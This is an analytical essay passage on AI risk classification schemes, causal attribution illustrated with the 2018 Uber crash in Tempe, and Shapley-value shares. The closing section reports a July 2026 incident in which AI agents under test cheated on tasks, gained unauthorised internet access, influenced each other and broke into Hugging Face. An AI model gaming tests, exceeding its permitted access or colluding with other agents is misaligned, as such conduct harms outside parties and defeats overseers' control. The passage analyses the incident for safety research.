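Two of the dimensions come close to recording scale. "Polarity" distinguishes risks from a single agent from risks that arise when several interact, but two chatbots and two governments fall into the same category. "Reach" records whether a harm mostly stays with those involved in the activity or spreads to outsiders. Chin classes the reach of biological weapons as "internalized", which seems wrong, since most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had nothing to do with making it.

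The pathways run from a hazard through an event to its consequences. In the biological example, a developer releases a biological design tool, and a malicious person uses it to design, produce and release a dangerous agent, which makes people ill. To estimate the risk, an analyst would need to know how likely each step is given the previous one, and what would happen without the tool.

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a capable group tries to make a biological weapon. The group has a 10% chance of success with the tool and a 4% chance without it. Half of all successes lead to a large outbreak. The yearly risk of a large outbreak is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1% with the tool and 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.4% without it, so the tool adds 0.6 percentage points. The 10% and 4% figures are the hardest to estimate. Chin reports that researchers still disagree about how much language models alone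 would help someone make a biological weapon.

The biological pathway follows one attack from start to finish, while Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control shifts from AI systems to employers, then to the labour market and households. In that pathway, capable AI leads to widespread use, which pushes people out of work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs.

Each of these arrows needs a different kind of evidence, and even thorough testing of the AI would not provide any of it. Employers might adopt AI slowly even if it can do the work. The example of the firm with 100 workers shows that greater output per worker can lead to either fewer jobs or more. Whether people without jobs can afford food depends on who receives the profits from AI and how governments set taxes and benefits.

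Chin has the most trouble with geopolitical risk, where an AI race raises international tension and leads to war. The hazard is a destabilised geopolitical environment, and the event "could be triggered by any event". Chin acknowledges that the hazard and event are less straightforward to identify here. Tension may explain why war is likely without explaining which incident starts it, so a diagram that requires a particular event doesn't suit this kind of explanation.

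The same event can also illustrate different risks in different schemes. Chin uses the flash crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because traders took years to automate the market that collapsed in minutes. Critch and Russell use it to illustrate diffusion of responsibility. Both uses are reasonable, since how the danger built up is a separate question from who was accountable.

Chin gives only one scenario for each risk and no probabilities. People can therefore use the diagrams to find places to intervene, such as limiting a design tool or preparing for a pandemic, but not to decide which intervention would help more.

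### Links between levels

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) includes levels explicitly. It divides structural risks into those that begin with social conditions, those that begin with an AI system, and harmful feedback loops. The first two classes follow a suggestion by Sam Clarke, who co-wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, and they roughly match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions. Kilian admits that it can be hard to say whether the social conditions or the AI system came first. A race that leads to unsafe AI, which then makes the race worse, could fit any of the three classes.

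Kilian then names trust, power and incentives as three forces behind structural risks, and places each at the individual, organisational, state and global levels. In one example, a state distrusts a rival and puts untested AI into its strategic defences before the rival can. This changes the balance between attack and defence, and could end in a global conflict. Kilian labels the steps with their levels, so a reader can see where the argument moves from one state to the whole system.

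The labels show where a translation is needed but don't supply it. To draw the first link, a researcher would need evidence that distrustful states adopt military AI earlier than others in a similar position. For the second, she would need to know how often the new systems fail or alarm the rival. The third depends on how the rival responds, which she can't find out by studying the first state. Singer's statements about rivalry lacked the same kind of premise.

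Three forces at four levels make 12 combinations, with 12 × 11 = 132 possible one-way links between them. Even a diagram with 20 arrows contains at least 20 causal claims, and readers can easily accept the whole diagram without checking each one.

Kilian also draws a causal loop diagram, in which a plus sign on an arrow means that one thing increases another. A loop of plus signs can level off or keep growing, and the signs alone don't show which. Suppose 10 false stories provoke a government to publish propaganda, which provokes more false stories. If each round produces half as many stories as the last, the total approaches 20. If each round produces 90% as many, the total approaches 100. At 110%, it keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

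Kilian proposes measuring structural change with an index that combines the spread of AI, its adoption by businesses and armed forces, the state of AI policy, and society's dependence on AI. Experts would convert press reports and other evidence into scores, which analysts could combine into one figure for a country or the world. Kilian acknowledges that the index would need rough proxies and judgement, and says the measures wouldn't directly quantify any specific risk.

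A combined score raises the problem of addition again. Suppose one country scores 9 for the spread of AI and 1 for weak policy, while another scores 5 for both. Each has a total of 10. But if rapid spread is dangerous mainly where policy is weak, multiplying might be more realistic, and that gives the first country 9 and the second 25. The index can't show which country is in more danger unless its designers know how the factors interact.

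### When a checklist is enough

One defence of mixed lists is that most people who use them aren't adding anything up. A pilot's pre-flight checklist might include the fuel, the doors and the weather. These belong to different levels, but that isn't a problem because a checklist only has to include everything important.

Overlap does little harm here and may help. A reviewer who misses a risk 20% of the time when it appears under one heading will miss it only 4% of the time when it appears under two, provided the misses are independent. Reading the second entry takes perhaps a minute.

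Including different levels in a checklist also helps people look for risks in different places. An engineer who reads "rogue AIs" will probably think about training methods, while "organisational risks" may remind her to check who can switch off the alarms. Slattery and colleagues recommend going through their 24 subdomains during design reviews. The average document they studied covered eight of these, so a team that relied on one typical framework would have no prompt for the other 16. Risks from several AI systems interacting appeared in 7% of documents.

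Even a checklist that leaves nothing out needs entries specific enough to make someone think of a danger they might have missed. A checklist with the single entry "anything else" covers every danger but is useless. Critch and Russell make the same point with a scheme that sorts harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which covers every case but wouldn't help anyone discover a new danger.

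People also need to know what a list covers. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement other assessments. That is sensible, but a company that used only the new list would get no reminder about bias. The Repository collects risks from existing frameworks, so it can't include a danger that nobody had yet described.

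The checklist defence doesn't hold when people use the same lists for counting. The Repository's figures count descriptions in documents, so a danger that 30 writers describe can count 30 times even if it has never happened. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements for the 37% of risks that come from human decisions (elsewhere they give 38%) and technical standards for the 42% that come from AI systems. This is reasonable advice about which kind of remedy suits which kind of cause. But the percentages are a poor guide to how much of each remedy is needed because, as the team acknowledges, the Repository doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are or how they interact.

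Rankings also depend on how finely the list is divided. Suppose experts distribute 100 points of concern among the international report's categories, giving 40 to malicious use and 30 each to malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use ranks first. If they then divide each category's points equally among its subsections, the four kinds of malicious use get 10 points each, while the two subsections in each of the other categories get 15 each. All four kinds of malicious use now rank below all the others, even though the experts' views haven't changed.

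Overlap between classes causes trouble when an organisation divides its budget by class. Suppose better computer security would cost £10 million and prevent £6 million of losses from criminals and another £6 million from AI systems that escape control. The total benefit of £12 million justifies the cost, but if one manager is responsible for misuse and another for malfunctions, neither has a good reason to pay for it alone. They would need to compare each remedy's benefit to the whole organisation, and a pathway model with decent estimates would help them more than any list of classes.

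The table compares the schemes for these uses as they stand, without extra data.

| Scheme | Finding gaps | Counting incidents | Ranking risks | Dividing a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Good, with prompts at several scales | Poor, because races often act through the other classes | Poor, for the same reason | Poor, because one remedy may serve several classes |
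| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Good within its scope | Possible for events, but not for conditions such as unemployment | Depends on how finely the categories are divided | Poor without estimates of what each remedy changes |
| Grey and Segerie | Good, with amplifiers as extra prompts | Poor, because the causes overlap | Some help from the severity scale | Shows that reducing an amplifier may help several classes, but not by how much |
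| Critch and Russell | Fair, though Type 1 is very broad | One class per harm, but the order of questions affects totals | Poor, because the types don't measure severity | Some help in choosing whom to regulate |
| Slattery and colleagues | Very good for risks somebody has already described | Poor, because the figures count descriptions | Poor without likelihood and severity | Poor without the effects of remedies |
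| Chin | Good for steps within a scenario, weaker for missing scenarios | Not designed for this | Needs probabilities and severity | Shows where to intervene, but needs estimates for each step |
| Kilian | Good for links between levels | Not designed for this | Depends on how the index combines its scores | Needs the strength of each link |

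## One accident explained at several levels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash as their example of an apparent accident with structural causes. Nine months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report. The investigators had examined the software, the employee in the driver's seat, the company and the state of Arizona, so we can compare explanations of the same death at several levels.

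### What the investigators found

The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 44 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". With each change it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

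The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than Uber's design allowed. The design also held back emergency braking for one second so that the software could check for a false alarm or the employee could take over, but nothing alerted the employee when that second began. When the second ended, the software didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only to prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

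The employee, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, would have had two to four seconds to react if she had been paying attention. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB called her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

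Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Uber said a new tablet had made it easier to take notes on the car's behaviour, and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two employees per car.

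The unit had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, though they had good reason to. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they had caught 18 operators breaking the company's rule against using phones and dismissed nine of them.

Arizona let companies test these cars without applying for permission or presenting a safety plan, as long as somebody was inside. The federal regulator invited developers to submit safety assessments, but didn't require them or evaluate the ones it received.

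The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. By law, the NTSB investigates causes and doesn't assign fault, so "probable cause" isn't a finding of blame.

### What the investigation changed

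Zwetsloot and Dafoe relied on earlier reporting. The table compares their account with the final report.

| The 2019 account | The NTSB's final report |
|---|---|
| The car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. | The sensors detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before. |
| Engineers had turned the emergency brake off. | Volvo's emergency braking was off. Uber's own was on, but with a delay and strict limits. |
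| They feared that over-sensitive brakes would make the car look bad next to competitors. | Volvo's system could interfere with Uber's radar and send conflicting brake commands. Uber delayed its own braking because of false alarms. |
| They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. | No finding. |

Most importantly, the earlier account treated two braking systems as one. The claim that emergency braking could have prevented the crash is more accurate for Volvo's system. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car either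 avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

Competitive pressure may have existed even though the NTSB didn't mention it. Engineers who worry about false alarms may partly be worrying that a jerky car will look bad to their boss. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's brake commands should take priority. The technical conflict was therefore real but solvable, and pressure to show quick progress might explain why nobody had solved it earlier.

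That is only a conjecture. To support it, an investigator would need evidence such as emails showing that engineers had considered the work and put it off to save time. Zwetsloot and Dafoe may well be right that incentives cause some apparent accidents, but the final report makes this crash a weaker example than it first seemed.

### Three labels and three remedies

Someone adding Herzberg's death to a database of AI incidents could defend at least three labels.

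| Label | Facts that support it | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The software lost track of Herzberg whenever it reclassified her. | Better software, with Volvo's braking left on as a backup |
| Negligence | The operator was looking at her phone, and Uber rarely checked its operators although it knew that some broke the rule. | A second employee in the car, an alarm for inattention and a proper safety department |
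| Structural harm | Arizona let any developer test in this way without showing that it had a plan to manage the risks. | Safety plans that a regulator must approve before testing begins |

Each label leaves something out. Nobody at Uber intended the software to lose track of a pedestrian, but the delay in braking worked as Uber had designed it, so only part of the system's behaviour was unintended. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said the crash wasn't an accident, because it was predictable "except for the exact time and place". He was using "accident" to mean something nobody could have foreseen, the connotation Krueger dislikes when people apply the word to AI.

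The remedies can be adopted together, even though the labels are competing alternatives. Uber made most of the changes in the first two rows before it resumed testing in December 2018. It reported that, in a simulation of the crash, its newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

The NTSB addressed only one of its six recommendations to Uber, because the company had already done so much. That recommendation was to finish building a safety management system. Two others went to the federal regulator, two to Arizona and one to an association of state motor vehicle officials. None was about disciplining operators, even though the NTSB had named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The omission makes some sense, because replacing her would do little good if the next operator found the job just as boring.

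The structural label also concerns more than this one death. The NTSB pointed out that other developers could still test in Arizona just as Uber had. By the time of its report, 62 developers had permits to test in California, but only 16 had sent the federal regulator a safety assessment. Weak rules help explain how much risk all these developers impose on the public, although estimating that risk from one company's crash would require translating between units of analysis.

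### When causal shares add up to too much

People who disagree about the label may try to settle it by working out each cause's share of the death. But an attentive operator, Volvo's braking system or Uber's later software would each probably have prevented it, so crediting each with saving a life would count three lives when only one person died.

The NTSB said that the effect of removing one layer of protection depends on which other layers exist and how well they work. Uber's decision to delay the software's braking and the operator's inattention each made the other more harmful.

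An example with invented probabilities makes the problem clearer. Suppose a company's yearly chance of causing a death depends on whether its software has a serious fault and whether the company is under competitive pressure.

| | No competitive pressure | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No system fault | 1% | 2% |
| System fault | 2% | 10% |

A company with both problems has a 10% risk, 9 percentage points above the 1% baseline. Fixing only the fault or removing only the pressure would lower the risk by 8 points, to 2%. If we treat these reductions as shares of the extra risk, each cause accounts for 8/9, or about 89%, and together they account for 178%.

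We get the opposite problem if we start with a company that has neither cause. Adding the fault alone raises its risk by 1 point, and so does adding the pressure alone. Together, these increases account for only 2 of the 9 points. The other 7 appear only when both causes are present, so we can't attribute them to one cause more than the other. Perhaps they arise because a company in a hurry doesn't take the time to find its faults.

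Assigning each cause a share of the extra risk does work if their effects add. Suppose the risk with both is 3% instead of 10%, and the other three figures stay the same. The extra risk is now 2 percentage points. Removing either cause lowers the risk by 1 point, and adding either to a company without it raises the risk by 1 point. We can then say that the fault accounts for half the extra risk, because fixing it would remove half.

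The causes' shares of the extra risk can add up to more than 100% even without a dramatic interaction. Suppose the baseline risk is 1% and each cause doubles the risk whether or not the other is present. A company with both causes has a risk of 4%, which is 3 points above the baseline. Removing either cause lowers the risk by 2 points, or two thirds of the extra risk, so the two shares add up to 133%.

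### Splitting the difference

An analyst who needs shares that add up to 9 can use the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group gains by cooperating. It takes every order in which the causes could be added and averages what each one contributes. With two causes there are only two orders:

- If the fault comes first, it adds 1 point and the pressure then adds 8.
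- If the pressure comes first, it adds 1 point and the fault then adds 8.

Each cause therefore gets (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5 points. With this method, the shares always add up to the total, causes that play identical roles get equal shares, and a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing. These are good reasons to use it to divide a bill between two companies that caused a loss together.

But an equal split of 4.5 points each is a convention, and no available remedy would lower the risk by that amount. Suppose each point of risk removed is worth £1 million and each remedy costs £5 million. The company should buy exactly one remedy, because the first it buys, whichever it is, removes risk worth £8 million, and the second then removes only £1 million more. If the company went by the Shapley values, it would value each remedy at £4.5 million and buy neither.

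The split also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose she divides competitive pressure into pressure from investors and pressure from rivals, and neither has any effect without the other. The fault's Shapley value falls from 4.5 points to about 3.3, and each kind of pressure has a value of about 2.8. Competition now seems to matter more than the fault, although nothing about the company has changed.

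The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic argument against such divisions in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), a paper on attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two people build a wall by laying bricks side by side, we can measure their contributions by counting each person's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each one built by measuring the mortar and bricks.

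Lewontin also warned that a statistical measure of a cause's importance applies only to the population in which researchers measured it. In the invented figures, a fault adds 1 point to a company's risk without competitive pressure and 8 points with it. In an industry where 10% of companies are under pressure, a fault therefore adds an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 points, compared with 7.3 points in an industry where 90% are. Two researchers studying identical faults in these industries could reach very different estimates of how much faults matter.

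This is why it is partly right to say that "the proportion that is structural" has no meaning. Someone who says that competition accounts for 80% of a risk should say what would change, and what would stay the same, if the competition went away.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Nobody had told them to break into another company's systems. OpenAI later cited the attack as a reason for pausing some of its training. Two reports published on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), help to explain why it happened.

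Some explanations concern the agents. OpenAI says that they were mainly trying to cheat on the test and rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded similar cheating during earlier training, so the company's actions help explain the agents' behaviour.

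The agents' behaviour can also be studied at the level of the individual agent or the group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three independent investigators, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. OpenAI found that they influenced each other, and that at least one dropped its objections after a message from another. Other agents refused to take part. A researcher who tested agents one at a time might therefore badly misjudge what a large group would do.

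Other explanations concern the company. OpenAI hadn't applied the safeguards from its public products to these tests. It later found that two of those safeguards reduced the agents' tendency to attack computer infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also said that if its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning had been running, it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

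Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one team saw an agent communicating without permission and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. This is reasonable if it means that the incident required both failures. Agents with no inclination to cheat would have had little reason to break in, and better safeguards would probably have stopped the ones that broke in. It does not show that each failure caused half the harm, because any such division would be only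 a convention, as the split of 4.5 points was.

Industry-level explanations concern how likely such incidents are in general. OpenAI expects many other developers' models to reach similar capabilities soon. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which major developers' agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test or made up results. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent more incidents like the one in July.

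This is good evidence that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's safeguards were missing from those particular tests. OpenAI says it reduced them to find out what its models could do. Competition may also have contributed, for example by leaving less time to secure the tests, but OpenAI doesn't say so and would have little reason to. As in Tempe, the technical reason could be true but incomplete.

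OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) groups its remedies under security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The alignment work is meant to change the agents, and the other remedies change how the company contains them and reacts to warnings. The NTSB was better placed to recommend changes for a whole industry, because it could address regulators as well as the company that had the crash.

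The independent evidence is also uneven across the levels. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning in late May and the response in early July, so most of what we know about the company's mistakes comes from the company itself. OpenAI published some embarrassing facts, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it left out others.

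A reader who commented on the investigators' LessWrong post criticised these terms and wanted AI companies to allow the kind of access that the NTSB gets. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. That would help to explain what the agents did, but investigators would also need to see staffing decisions, deadlines and messages between managers to explain what the company did. They would have to look specifically for competitive pressure too, since the NTSB did not settle whether such pressure had played any part in the Tempe crash, even though its report was thorough.
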